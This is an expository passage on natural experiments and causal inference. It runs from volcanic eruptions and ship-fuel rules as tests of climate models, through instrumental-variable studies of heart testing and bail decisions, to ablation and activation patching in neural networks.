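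Something other than water vapour might have amplified the cooling. Soden and colleagues mention clouds as a possibility, but they could not test it with their model because they had specified its clouds in advance. They could, however, check whether water vapour had changed as the model predicted. At the peak of the cooling, the atmosphere had lost about 3% of its water vapour, both in the model and in the observations.

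Most of that vapour was near the ground. Vapour high in the atmosphere is harder to measure but has a disproportionate effect on escaping heat. To measure it, they used a satellite channel that picks up heat radiated by water vapour in the upper air. When that air cools, it radiates less, but if it also dries, the satellite receives more heat from the warmer air below. Cooling without drying would have lowered the channel's temperature reading by about 0.8°C, more than twice the fall that the satellites recorded, so the upper air must have dried too.

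The study's main weakness is that Pinatubo affected the whole globe, which left no unaffected region for a difference-in-differences calculation. Soden and colleagues had to use the five months before the eruption as their baseline. An El Niño, a periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, could have distorted this comparison because it lasted through much of the early 1990s. But it began before the eruption, so the baseline included part of its effect, and removing its estimated influence changed the average cooling only from 0.30°C to 0.33°C. Both figures are much closer to the prediction of the model with the feedback than to that of the model without it.

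### Why a model change and a natural event work better together

The Pinatubo study needed both observations and a model. The observations showed that the Earth cooled and its air dried after the eruption. But cold air holds less vapour anyway, so the drying might have been a by-product of the cooling and added nothing to it. Running the model with the feedback on and then off gave an estimate of how much cooling to expect in each case, 0.31°C if the drying adds to the cooling and 0.19°C if it doesn't. These figures describe only the model, so they had to be compared with the cooling that was observed.

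Combining them also removes some of the errors that can mislead an ordinary sensitivity experiment. Each version's response is the difference between its own runs with and without the eruption, so a constant error, such as the model always being 1°C too warm, cancels. A compensating error can still produce the right answer, but only if it changes the model's response to the eruption by about the right amount. For example, a simulated ocean that lost heat too easily could make up for a missing feedback. Checking the intermediate steps, as Soden and colleagues did with sunlight and vapour, makes such an error less likely to go unnoticed.

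In *The dust settles on water vapor feedback*, a commentary published with the study, Del Genio (2002) took the results to suggest that greenhouse warming would also bring a substantial feedback. Soden and colleagues agreed, but noted that volcanic particles and greenhouse gases alter the Earth's energy balance in different ways.

### Two analyses of the Holuhraun eruption

Most of Pinatubo's particles were too high to affect ordinary clouds, but the fissure that opened at Holuhraun in Iceland in 2014 released its sulphur dioxide at low altitude. At its peak it emitted about 120,000 tonnes a day, about four times as much as all 28 members of the European Union combined. The air over the North Atlantic is otherwise fairly clean, so the clouds there should have been sensitive to the added particles.

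Aerosols may affect clouds in several ways. For a given amount of water, smaller droplets reflect more sunlight. They also collide less effectively to form rain, so a cloud may keep more of its water, last longer and cover more of the sky. But smaller droplets may also make a cloud mix with the dry air above it and evaporate faster, which would have the opposite effect. A cloud's *optical depth* τ, which measures how much light it blocks, depends approximately on its water and its droplet size:

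τ ≈ 3L / (2ρr)

Here L is the *liquid water path* (the mass of liquid water above each square metre), ρ is the density of water and r is the droplet radius. If r falls from 14 to 12 micrometres and L stays the same, τ rises by about 17%. A 17% increase in L with no change in r would have the same effect, so a test of the droplet formula has to measure r and L separately.

Malavelle, Haywood and colleagues (2017), in *Strong constraints on aerosol–cloud interactions from volcanic eruptions*, compared satellite measurements from September and October 2014 with averages for the same months in 2002–2013. The droplet radius was 0.98 micrometres smaller than usual in September and 0.97 smaller in October, but they detected no change in liquid water path and almost none in cloud cover. In September, unusual easterly winds had carried pollution from Europe into part of the region, so the volcano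 may not have caused all of that month's change. They found no such problem in October, and based their comparison of models mainly on that month.

They ran four climate models with and without the eruption, steering the simulated winds towards the observed ones so that both runs had the same weather. Two of the four were versions of the British model HadGEM3 with different aerosol schemes, so comparing them comes close to testing one part. With the newer scheme, which tracks the number of particles as well as their mass, the eruption reduced the October droplet radius by 0.68 micrometres and barely changed the amount of water in the clouds. With the older scheme, which tracks only mass, the droplets shrank too much.

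The American model CAM5-NCAR got the droplet size about right but predicted an increase in the liquid water path of more than 16 grams per square metre. The observed liquid water path had a year-to-year standard deviation of only about 4.5 grams, so an increase that large should have been visible. Malavelle and colleagues rejected this model and the older version of HadGEM3, and accepted the newer version and CAM5-Oslo, a related Norwegian model.

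They also concluded that aerosols have little effect on clouds beyond changing the droplet size. This conclusion is less secure than their rejection of CAM5-NCAR, because a year with an increase of 5 grams in the liquid water path would have looked ordinary. The effects of the weather could also have hidden a moderate increase in cloud cover.

In 2022, Chen, Haywood and colleagues returned to the eruption in *Machine-learning reveals climate forcing from aerosols is dominated by increased cloud cover*, with a better estimate of what the clouds would have been like without it. An average of earlier Octobers is a good estimate only if the weather in October 2014 was typical, but the sea in the south of the region was unusually cold. The cold was apparently unrelated to the volcano and could have changed the cloud cover by itself.

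Researchers trained a machine-learning model to predict clouds from the weather, using data from 2001 to 2020 but excluding 2014. They then gave it the weather of October 2014 and compared its predictions with the clouds satellites observed. To check the method, they left out each ordinary year in turn and predicted its clouds with a model trained on the others. In these tests, the observed number of droplets averaged 0.99 times the prediction, compared with 1.27 times in October 2014.

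| | Malavelle and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite data | One satellite, 2002–2014 | Two satellites, 2001–2020 |
| Estimate of clouds without the eruption | Average of the same month in earlier years | Prediction from the weather of October 2014 |
| Droplet radius in October | 0.97 micrometres smaller | 1.3 micrometres smaller (15.2 to 13.9) |
| Liquid water path | No detectable change | No significant change |
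| Cloud cover | No detectable change | 11% greater |

An 11% increase in cloud cover would be, for example, a rise from 36% of the sky to 40%. Chen and colleagues attribute 61% (± 23) of the eruption's cooling effect through clouds to greater cover, 37% (± 18) to smaller droplets and 2% (± 17) to additional water. The first two ranges overlap, so the evidence that cover increased is stronger than the evidence that cover mattered more than droplet size.

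The machine-learning model in this study is purely predictive, which is enough here because it only has to forecast the clouds of a year without an eruption. Jim Haywood, who worked on both studies, emphasises in Cosmos that the new method, unlike the earlier work, does not rely on models. It does not rely on the climate models being tested against the eruption, but its weather data came from a reanalysis, which depends partly on a forecasting model.

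The method could also give a wrong result if the eruption altered the weather. For example, if the particles made the air more humid and the humidity increased cloud cover, a prediction based on the humid air would already include part of the volcano's effect, and the comparison would leave that part out. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the cold sea might make the predictions less certain, though they judge its influence insignificant.

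Chen and colleagues can't yet explain how the cloud cover increased. Neither study found more water in the clouds, although the usual explanation is that clouds last longer and spread further because they keep more water. Malavelle and colleagues also saw little change in rainfall. The effects of less rain and faster evaporation on the amount of water may have cancelled out. The evidence that the particles increased cloud cover is therefore stronger than the evidence for any explanation of how they did so.

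### Replacing cloud formulas and testing them on the eruption

Wang, Neubauer and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges in global climate models to represent cloud response to aerosols*, tested six climate models against the 2022 estimates. The models differ in how many extra droplets the eruption produced, so the team measured how strongly each cloud property responded to a given change in droplet number. The observed figure for cloud cover is 0.42, meaning that a 10% rise in droplet number increases cloud cover by about 4%. Its 90% range is wide, from 0.09 to 1.06, yet five of the six models fell below it and the sixth barely reached the lower end.

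The models did much better on optical depth, but mostly because their errors cancelled out. In the observations, droplet size contributed 0.37 to the response of optical depth and water contributed 0.02, for a total of 0.39. A model in which each contributed 0.2 would have almost the same total, even though its effect on droplet size would be far too weak and its effect on water far too strong. Five of the six models had errors in these directions. Only the French model CNRM-ESM2-1 came close on both.

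Some of the models that failed on cloud cover are closely related to models that passed in 2017. UKESM1 is built around HadGEM3, and CAM5.3-Oslo is a version of the Norwegian model. The 2017 models passed when the satellite data showed no detectable change in cover, and the related models failed after Chen and colleagues had found one.

Wang and colleagues looked for the source of the error by replacing parts of the German-Swiss model ECHAM6.3-HAM2.3. They tried five combinations of cloud formulas, then did ten more runs that each changed one setting, such as how readily droplets turn into rain. None of these reproduced the observed increase in cover. They also repeated five of the experiments ten times each and found that chance variation within the model was about a tenth as large as the gap between the model and the observations.

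In five of the six models, the formula for cloud cover depends only on relative humidity, so extra particles can affect cover only indirectly. This could explain the weak response, but cover still responded too weakly when Wang and colleagues substituted a formula that also uses the amount of liquid water, or one that follows the growth and decay of cloud cover over time. The fault may therefore be in something that all these versions share, such as how they simulate rain or the mixing of clouds with dry air, but the reruns haven't identified it.

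All six models failed against the same estimate, so an error in that estimate would count against all of them. The method has some independent support from a volcano in Hawaii, where the trade winds carry the plume in one direction. Wang and colleagues report that researchers who applied the method there found large changes in the clouds downwind and negligible ones upwind. If the method tended to produce false effects, they should have appeared upwind too.

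### The 2020 limit on sulphur in ship fuel

A change in shipping rules provides the opposite test, because it removed aerosols instead of adding them. In January 2020, the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, cut the general limit on sulphur in ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. If aerosols increase cloud cover, cover along busy shipping lanes should have fallen and the cloud droplets should have grown. The agency had set the date years in advance, so the timing did not depend on the weather in 2020. The cleaner ocean beside each lane provides a comparison region. Wang and colleagues want researchers to study the rule together with Holuhraun, because the response of clouds also depends on the weather and existing pollution.

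A whole shipping lane may be more informative than the bright trail of cloud behind a single ship. *Ship-track-based assessments overestimate the cooling effect of anthropogenic aerosol* (2020) concludes that suitable natural experiments need continuous pollution. A brief burst of particles brightens a cloud before slower adjustments, such as losing water through mixing, can offset the brightening. Clouds over busy lanes receive exhaust almost all the time, so they have had time to adjust.

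The rule also has confounders. The COVID-19 pandemic reduced shipping and industrial pollution in the same year, and ship exhaust drifts beyond the lanes, so the neighbouring ocean is somewhat affected too. Global temperature is even harder to interpret because it also depends on greenhouse gases and El Niño. We can't tell from the record warmth of 2024 alone how much the rule contributed.

Estimates of the rule's effect on global temperature therefore depend heavily on climate models. Wang and colleagues cite Jordan and Henry (2024), who used UKESM1 and found that the rule accelerates global warming by up to three years. Since cloud cover in UKESM1 responded too weakly to Holuhraun, the model may underestimate the rule's effect. But we can't simply scale the estimate up, because models also differ in how much a given change in clouds alters the Earth's energy balance. Wang and colleagues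 note that the American model CESM2 has cloud responses similar to those of CNRM-ESM2-1, but about three times the overall effect on that balance.

### Wisconsin and South Carolina

Northcott's comparison of two states is much weaker than any of these cases. In the 2016 Democratic primaries, Hillary Clinton won about 73% of the vote in South Carolina but only about 43% in Wisconsin. Northcott says that comparing states in effect offers a natural experiment, which "with due care" can establish that the different percentages of Black voters explain some of the difference in Clinton's vote. He calls this explanation partial and slightly imprecise. He doesn't specify what due care involves.

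The two results alone can't establish even a partial explanation. Here are some made-up figures that match them.

| | South Carolina | Wisconsin |
|---|---|---|
| Black share of voters | 60% | 10% |
| Clinton's share among Black voters | 85% | 70% |
| Clinton's share among other voters | 55% | 40% |
| Clinton's total | 73% | 43% |

If South Carolina's electorate had been 10% Black, like Wisconsin's, Clinton would have won 0.1 × 85% + 0.9 × 55% = 58% of the vote there. The racial makeup of the electorate therefore accounts for 15 of the 30 points between the states, and the other 15 come from something that made both groups more favourable to her in South Carolina. But the totals would be the same if race made no difference, and 73% of every group in South Carolina and 43% of every group in Wisconsin had voted for her. To tell which is right, a researcher needs data on how each group voted,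 such as exit polls.

Even with that information, the 15 points only describe how people voted and don't explain why. Black voters may also differ from other voters in age, religion or income, and one of these differences might have made them favour Clinton. A model that used religion instead of race could predict the same gap between the states, so comparing the states would not support one model over the other.

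No event changed the Black share of the electorate in only one of the two states, so there is no earlier difference between them to subtract. The states also voted more than a month apart, South Carolina in February and Wisconsin in April. The campaign changed in the meantime, and Clinton's large victory in South Carolina may have influenced later contests, including Wisconsin, the comparison state.

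Northcott acknowledges that the effect of ethnicity on voting is not completely stable across states, and it also varies between elections. In 2008, Clinton lost South Carolina heavily to Barack Obama, who had overwhelming support among its Black voters. Black voters' support helped her in 2016, when she faced a different opponent.

Something closer to a natural experiment would require a change in the electorate for reasons unrelated to the candidates. For example, a court might order half of a state's counties to simplify voter registration, and more Black residents might then vote in those counties. Researchers could compare the change in a party's vote there with the change in the other counties, although they would still have to separate the effect of the new Black voters from that of other people who voted because of the ruling.

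## Testing what an opaque predictor says about the world

The researchers who studied Pinatubo could switch off the water-vapour feedback because it was a separate part of their model with a known meaning. Many predictors have no such parts. A program that estimates a patient's heart attack risk from thousands of entries in her medical record may combine hundreds of decision trees, none of which stands for anything in her body. Researchers can still sort patients by predicted risk and look for a natural experiment in how doctors treated them. This can show whether the predictions identify patients whom a treatment helps.

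### Dividing one difference by another

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether an invasive heart test saves lives. It can't simply compare patients who had the test with patients who didn't, because doctors test the patients who seem most ill. But doctors on some shifts test more readily than doctors on others, and when patients fall ill doesn't depend on who is on duty. In an invented example, of 10,000 patients who arrive during low-testing shifts, 650 are tested and 280 die within a year. Of another 10,000 who arrive during high-testing shifts, 1,300 are tested and 260 die within a year.

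The shift is an *instrument*, a source of variation that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. The method of *instrumental variables* divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in treatment:

effect of a test = (2.6% − 2.8%) / (13% − 6.5%) ≈ −3%

The keen shifts did 650 more tests and had 20 fewer deaths, so each extra test reduced the risk of death by about 3 percentage points. This is an average for the patients whose testing depended on the shift, which economists call a *local average treatment effect*. It doesn't apply to the 650 whom even a cautious shift would test, or to the 8,700 whom no shift would test.

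The estimate is valid only if both kinds of shift receive similar patients and the shift affects deaths only through testing. Keen shifts must also test everyone a cautious shift would have tested. Small departures from these conditions bias the estimate more when the instrument is weak. If the keen shifts received slightly healthier patients, whose death rate would have been 0.1 points lower anyway, the imbalance would add about 1.5 points to the apparent benefit of a test. If the testing rates differed by only 0.5 points instead of 6.5, the same imbalance would add 20 points.

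Now suppose the hospital also has an opaque predictor, and uses it to divide the patients by risk.

| Predicted risk | Patients on each kind of shift | Tests (cautious, keen) | Deaths (cautious, keen) | Change in risk of death per extra test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,000 | 450, 900 | 180, 180 | 0 |
| High | 1,000 | 200, 400 | 100, 80 | −10 points |
| All | 10,000 | 650, 1,300 | 280, 260 | −3 points |

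The average benefit of 3 points combines a benefit of 10 points for high-risk patients with none for the rest. The causal evidence still comes entirely from the shifts. If the hospital had divided its patients at random, both groups would be expected to show a benefit of about 3 points, so the difference between them is evidence that the predictor distinguishes patients who benefit from those who don't. But a predictor with different inputs would do equally well if it grouped the patients the same way, so we can't tell from the result which inputs correspond to causes.

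### Which patients benefit from a heart test

In the working paper *Diagnosing Physician Error* (2019, revised 2021), Mullainathan and Obermeyer used this design to study whether physicians were testing the right people for new blockages in the arteries that supply the heart. Their data covered 246,265 emergency visits to a large American hospital between January 2010 and May 2015. The definitive test is catheterization, in which a cardiologist passes an instrument into the arteries and injects dye. It costs tens of thousands of dollars and can cause a stroke or kidney failure. Sometimes a cheaper stress test comes first. Physicians ordered one or both tests after about 3% of visits, and 14.6% of the tested patients went on to have a blockage treated, usually with a stent, which reopens the artery.

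The predictor combined two kinds of statistical model and used 16,405 variables, including past diagnoses, laboratory results and the symptom the triage nurse recorded. Mullainathan and Obermeyer trained it to predict whether a test would lead to treatment, then checked it on patients left out of the training data. Among those whom physicians had tested, the share who needed treatment rose from 1% in the tenth with the lowest predicted risk to 55% in the tenth with the highest. The researchers estimated that 62% of the tests cost more than $150,000 per year of life saved, although testing as a whole cost $89,714 per year of life saved.

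The predictions were less reliable for patients whom nobody had tested. Physicians can see how a patient looks and what an electrocardiogram shows, so they may have had good reasons not to test someone whose record looked alarming. Physicians had found 266 blockages among the held-out patients. If the predictions had also been right for untested patients, testing the high-risk ones would have found about ten times as many, which Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered implausible. They built a new model that included electrocardiograms for patients who had them, and it lowered the predicted risk for 97.5% of patients. This is the *selective labels* problem, in which the outcomes needed to check a predictor exist only for the cases that somebody chose to test.

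They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. Overall, 1.1% died, had a dangerous heart rhythm or turned out to have heart damage. Among those whose predicted risk matched the top tenth of tested patients, the figure was 15.6%. The predictor had exaggerated these patients' risk, but the actual rate was still well above the 2% at which clinical guidelines recommend considering a test.

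That doesn't show that a test would have helped them. Physicians may have recognised the danger but judged the patients too frail for treatment. Mullainathan and Obermeyer point out that physicians give an electrocardiogram to anyone they suspect of having a blockage, however frail. High-risk patients who never received an electrocardiogram had an adverse event rate of 4.3%, so physicians had apparently overlooked at least some of the risk.

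Comparing shifts provides more direct evidence. Testing depends partly on who is working, since a triage nurse may not notice that a patient is sweating or may not mention it to the physician. Mullainathan and Obermeyer didn't know who was on each team, but they knew when shifts began and ended. For each patient, they calculated the testing rate among the other patients on the same shift, controlling for year, week, weekday and hour. When this rate was one standard deviation (2.3 percentage points) higher, the patient's own chance of a test rose by 0.19 percentage points, which is 6.7% of the usual rate. Age, sex, race, income and risk factors for heart disease did not differ significantly between high-testing and low-testing shifts, and predicted risk differed very slightly.

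Arriving on a high-testing shift had no detectable effect on later heart problems or deaths when averaged over all patients, but it reduced both for patients at high predicted risk. When Mullainathan and Obermeyer simulated moving the riskiest fifth of patients to the quarter of shifts that tested most, the share who died within a year fell by 2.5 percentage points from 7.7%, or about a third.

This supports the causal claim that more testing improves survival among high-risk patients whose testing depends on the shift. Mullainathan and Obermeyer acknowledge that they can't draw conclusions about patients whom even the highest-testing shift would not test. They also argue that if high-testing teams gave better care in other ways, other patients should have benefited too. That rules out better care in general, but not better heart care. A team that is quick to suspect a blockage may also be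 quick to give blood thinners or monitor the patient closely, which would help the same high-risk patients even without a test.

The evidence that high-risk patients benefit from more testing is stronger than the evidence for how much they benefit. Mullainathan and Obermeyer assumed, based on clinical trials, that prompt treatment reduces death and illness by 25%. In their simulation, deaths fell by more than that across the whole high-risk group, even though only some of these patients would have had an extra test, and not all of those would have had a blockage. Some of the trials compared immediate with delayed catheterization, so finding a blockage that would otherwise have gone unnoticed may help patients more than treatment did in the trials. The evidence also comes from a single hospital. In data on 4.4 million Medicare visits, Mullainathan and Obermeyer found similar signs that doctors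 test the wrong people, but those records lacked the arrival times needed to repeat the comparison of shifts.

None of this identifies a cause of blockages. Mullainathan and Obermeyer also fitted simpler models that could use only a limited number of inputs. The model that best predicted test results used 224 inputs, while the one that best predicted physicians' decisions used 49, which suggests that physicians rely on too simple an idea of risk. The researchers caution that the choice of inputs is somewhat arbitrary, because many of them carry overlapping information. They therefore draw a conclusion only from the number of inputs each model used, not from which inputs it selected.

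### Strict and lenient judges

Bail decisions present the same difficulty. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial in jail or at home, a decision that is supposed to depend on what the defendant would do if released. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, trained a model to predict this from several years of New York City court records. They could check its predictions only for defendants whom judges had released. A judge may have jailed someone because of threatening behaviour in court that was never recorded in the file, so released defendants with similar files may be a poor guide to how that person would have behaved.

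To deal with this, they relied on courts assigning cases to judges almost at random, and on some judges releasing many more defendants than others. Suppose that two judges each hear 100 similar cases. The lenient judge releases 90 defendants, of whom 18 commit a crime before trial. The strict judge releases 80, of whom 14 do. Now use the model to pick the 10 defendants with the highest predicted risk from the lenient judge's 90, and treat them as if they had been jailed. Because the judge released these 10, we know whether they committed a crime. If 7 of them did, then so did 11 of the remaining 80, compared with 14 of the 80 whom the strict judge released. The model has chosen the additional 10 people to jail better than the strict judge did.

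This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved. It does require that the two judges received similar cases and are about equally good at choosing the first 10 defendants to jail. Researchers can remove people from the lenient judge's released group and see how the rest behaved, but they can't add people the judge jailed, because nobody knows what those people would have done.

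In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues found that ranking defendants by predicted risk could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. These figures depend on stronger assumptions than the comparison of judges does, because the new ranking would release some people judges had jailed, and the researchers had to estimate how those people would have behaved if released.

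Here the claim about the world is that using the predictions to choose whom to jail would lead to less crime than judges' own choices. It could be true even if every input, such as an earlier missed court date, were only a proxy. But a lower crime rate wouldn't show that this decision rule is better overall, because judges may also care about matters the model wasn't trained to predict, such as racial inequality or whether a crime is violent.

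Leniency can also serve as a conventional instrument. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* uses it to estimate the effects of release separately for Black and white defendants close to the line between jail and release. If judges apply the same standard to both groups, defendants at that line should be equally risky, so a difference between the two effects is evidence of bias. This result is again about what judges do. So is a later estimate by the economist Ashesh Rambachan, reported in Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, that at least 20% of New York City judges make systematic mistakes in predicting defendants' misconduct.

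Kleinberg and colleagues' results don't show what would happen if judges saw the predictions but could still ignore them. Albright (2024), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied a natural experiment in which judges received a computer's recommendation in some cases but not in others. Showing judges a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 50% more common in borderline cases. Albright suggests that the recommendation protects a judge's reputation if the defendant later commits a violent crime. The increase in leniency might occur even if the predictions behind the recommendation were poor.

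Researchers are still developing methods for separating these questions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, discusses statistical techniques by Ben-Michael and colleagues for evaluating a new system with data that the existing decision-makers produced. Ben-Michael and colleagues demonstrated the techniques on criminal justice, where selective labels are as serious a problem as in a hospital.

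### From a photograph to a feature with a name

The predictor remained opaque throughout the hospital and bail studies. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) tried to extract a causal hypothesis from an opaque predictor. They trained a neural network on mug shots from Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, to predict whether a judge would jail the person pictured. They claimed only that faces predict what judges do, not that faces reveal who will commit a crime.

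Given one jailed and one released defendant, the network would rank them correctly about 62.5% of the time. This is modest, but judges' decisions are hard to predict from any information, and the face alone accounted for between a quarter and almost half of the variation that Ludwig and Mullainathan could predict. Detention rates differed by 20.4 percentage points between the quarters of defendants with the highest and lowest predictions, compared with only 4.8 points between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes.

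Race, age, sex, skin colour and the facial traits that psychologists already thought important, such as apparent trustworthiness, together explained only 22.3% of the variation in the network's predictions. To find out what else the predictions depended on, Ludwig and Mullainathan had a program alter a mug shot until the predicted chance of detention rose or fell as much as possible, while changing little else. They showed the resulting pairs of artificial faces to people recruited online, who guessed which face had the higher prediction and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their accuracy rose to nearly 70%, and many of them then said the difference was that one face looked better groomed.

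A separate group of people rated real mug shots for grooming, and their ratings partly matched the network's predictions. Ludwig and Mullainathan then repeated the procedure with grooming held constant. This time, people said one face was heavier, meaning wider or puffier. The researchers had other people name the features because they themselves might have read their own ideas into the pictures, as people do with ink blots. The method still depends on human concepts, so it can't discover a feature that nobody has words for.

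Both features also predicted real judges' detention decisions. Detention rates were 5.5 percentage points lower in the best-groomed quarter of defendants than in the worst-groomed quarter, and 7 points lower in the quarter with the heaviest faces than in the quarter with the thinnest. These are associations, and judges might have been responding to illness, poverty or drug use, which might have been more common among untidy defendants. Ludwig and Mullainathan found that the features did not seem to be simply proxies for mental illness, substance abuse or poverty, though they could check only the factors they had measured.

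Ludwig and Mullainathan also ran an experiment in which people acted as judges. Each participant saw a defendant's criminal record with a mug shot that the researchers had randomly altered to look better or worse groomed, or heavier or thinner. Participants were more likely to jail defendants with less groomed or thinner faces. Because the alterations were random, this is good evidence that the faces affected the participants' decisions. But the participants were members of the public making hypothetical decisions from photographs, and Ludwig and Mullainathan say that establishing a causal effect on actual judges is beyond the scope of their article.

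A natural experiment could provide the missing evidence. If the showers at a county jail broke down for a few weeks, defendants would arrive in court less well groomed for a reason unrelated to their cases. Researchers could compare detention rates during the breakdown with those before and after it, and with those in a neighbouring county. They would have to check that the breakdown didn't affect judges in another way, for example by making them reluctant to send anyone to a jail without working showers. The test would depend on people having first named the feature, because researchers can't look for an event that changes a feature they can't describe.

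### Whether opacity or missing evidence prevents understanding

Philosophers disagree about how much the opacity of such models matters. Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that the main obstacle to learning about the world from a neural network is *link uncertainty* rather than opacity. Link uncertainty is her term for a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to what it is supposed to represent.

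Her main example is a model that is easy to understand. In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling represented a neighbourhood as a checkerboard with two kinds of coin. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After enough moves, the board is segregated, although no coin would move out of an evenly mixed area. The model shows that segregation could arise from mild preferences alone. Explaining why a real city is segregated also requires evidence that people there have such preferences and act on them. Sullivan reports that limited evidence of this kind appeared only about twenty years later. Although Schelling's model is transparent, it would have explained no real segregation if discrimination by institutions had caused all of it.

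She also argues that hidden details often do no harm. A program that runs Schelling's model could calculate each move in any of several ways, and a social scientist doesn't need to know which one the programmer chose, as long as the choice doesn't change the result.

Critics can reply that Schelling's model is opaque only in its details. Researchers knew its main rule, so they knew to look for evidence about people's preferences. Nobody can state the rule that a neural network follows when it predicts detention from pixels, so it is unclear which feature of the world researchers need to link to the model. Freiesleben and colleagues cite the philosopher Florian Boge, among others, for the related point that a machine-learning model doesn't represent the underlying causal mechanism in a form people can grasp. If the critics are right, opacity is one reason the link is uncertain, and researchers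 can't treat the two as separate problems.

The studies of patients and defendants suggest that each side is right about a different kind of claim. Mullainathan and Obermeyer didn't need to know how the predictor calculated risk to gather evidence that high-risk patients benefit from testing, as one would expect from Sullivan's view. But they didn't learn why those patients were at risk. Ludwig and Mullainathan wanted to know which features of a face influenced judges, so they had to make part of the network's behaviour intelligible before they could test anything.

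Freiesleben and colleagues give a more precise account of what we can learn by interpreting a model. They note that in many traditional models, every element stands for something. In a Newtonian model of the Earth and Moon, one number is the Moon's mass and another is the strength of gravity. This can also be true of a simple statistical model. In one they fitted to students' grades, marked out of 20, one number described how grades in two subjects were related. Each additional point in Portuguese went with 0.77 more points in mathematics (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.91).

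A neural network that used thirty other facts about each student might predict mathematics grades better, but none of its internal numbers would have such a meaning. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore recommend using the whole model to answer a question about the data, such as what the average mathematics grade is among students with a given grade in Portuguese. A well-trained network can provide a good estimate because its predictions approximate average outcomes. They call a method for getting such an answer from a model a *property descriptor*. The method has to use realistic combinations of inputs, which partial dependence plots can fail to do, and it should come with an estimate of its uncertainty.

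The answer would still be an association, because students who do well in Portuguese may do well in mathematics for other reasons, such as help from their parents. An instrument could test the causal claim. Suppose a lottery gave half the schools in a district an extra hour of Portuguese a week, and this raised their students' average grade by 1 point in Portuguese and 0.2 points in mathematics. The ratio estimate would be 0.2, provided that the extra hour didn't replace a mathematics lesson or otherwise affect mathematics grades except through Portuguese. The simple model's 0.77 could accurately describe how the grades vary together and still be almost four times the effect of improving a student's Portuguese.

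## Testing the internal parts of a neural network

The hospital and bail studies did not examine the internal parts of their predictors, but researchers can do this with a neural network. A network consists of *units* arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies numbers from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. The number it passes on is its *activation*. Anyone with the network's files can read every activation, change one, and rerun the later layers with everything else unchanged. This is a true intervention, so testing claims about a network seldom requires natural experiments. A post by the Stanford AI Lab describes deep learning models as closed, deterministic systems in which we know every causal relationship between the components.

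Researchers lack a justified way to divide the network into meaningful parts. Unlike the ECMWF's convection scheme, which was written to represent convection, a network's units weren't designed to represent anything. One unit often responds to several unrelated things, and one concept may involve many units. Changing a unit shows exactly how it affects the output, but not whether it makes sense to study that unit by itself.

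In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez doubts that anyone can give a true scientific explanation of a deep network's output. One of his reasons is that many different sets of weights predict about equally well, so nobody can verify which set produced the output. That may apply to a network whose owner keeps it private, but researchers who have the files can look up the weights. His other reason, which is harder to answer, is that even if we could see all the weights, the effect of each input depends on all the others, and it isn't clear how to interpret the numbers. Researchers in *mechanistic interpretability* try to overcome this second difficulty.

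### Removing a unit and copying a value

The simplest test is *ablation*, in which researchers neutralise a part, for example by setting its activation to zero, and see what the network does without it. This can miss an important unit if another one takes over. Suppose a tiny network receives the number of degrees of frost, x, and should output a risk score equal to x. It has two units:

A = x

B = max(0, x − A)

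The output is A + B, where B is a backup that makes up any shortfall in A. Normally A equals x, so B is zero and A produces the whole output. Here are the results for a cold night with 4 degrees of frost and a mild one with 1 degree.

| Run | A | B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold night, unchanged | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cold night, A set to 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cold night, B set to 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cold night, both set to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
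| Mild night, unchanged | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Mild night, A copied from the cold night | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Cold night, A copied from the mild night | 1 | 3 | 4 |

Removing either unit alone changes nothing, so a researcher who ablated one unit at a time would conclude that neither mattered. Removing both lowers the output by 4, all of it interaction as defined for the cloud and soil formulas. The ablations give the same results for A and B, so the activations are needed to tell which unit normally contributes to the output. B is zero in the unchanged runs, so that unit is A. The run with both units at zero therefore also shows what happens if A is removed and B stays at its normal value.

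The last two rows use *activation patching*, which copies an internal value from one run into another. Copying A from the cold night into the mild one raises the output from 1 to 4, so A can control the output. Copying A from the mild night into the cold one has no effect, because B makes up the missing 3. A researcher who patches in only one direction may therefore miss A's role. In 2023, Thomas McGrath and colleagues described similar "self-repair" in language models, which they called the Hydra effect.

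### Matching a network to a simple causal model

Once researchers know which units are important, they still need to find out what those units compute. They often do this by proposing a simple causal model and checking whether the network works the same way. The simple model is a *causal abstraction* of the network if we can match its variables to parts of the network so that corresponding interventions give corresponding results.

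The Stanford AI Lab gives the example of a network that adds three numbers. One hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get an intermediate sum, S, and then adds the third. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, S would be 4 and the output 9. For 4, 5 and 6, S would be 9 and the output 15. To test the hypothesis, a researcher copies the part of the network thought to hold S from the second run into the first. An output of 14 (9 + 5) would support the hypothesis. If that part instead held the sum of the last two numbers, the output would be 12 (1 + 11).

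Researchers repeat such swaps for many pairs of inputs. The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps for which the network's output matches the simple model's prediction. A network can add perfectly and still have a low score, because it may compute the sum differently from the simple model.

S may not have a unit of its own. Suppose one unit holds S + w and another holds S − w. For the inputs 1, 3 and 5, they hold 9 and −1. Half their sum is S, and half their difference is w. To change S from 4 to 9, the researcher converts the units into S and w, replaces S, and converts back, which gives 14 and 4. This conversion rule is called an *alignment map*. *Distributed alignment search* learns the map by adjusting it until the swaps produce the predicted outputs. The method can find variables that no single unit represents, but it does so by adjusting the map to pass the test.

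### Many explanations of one small network

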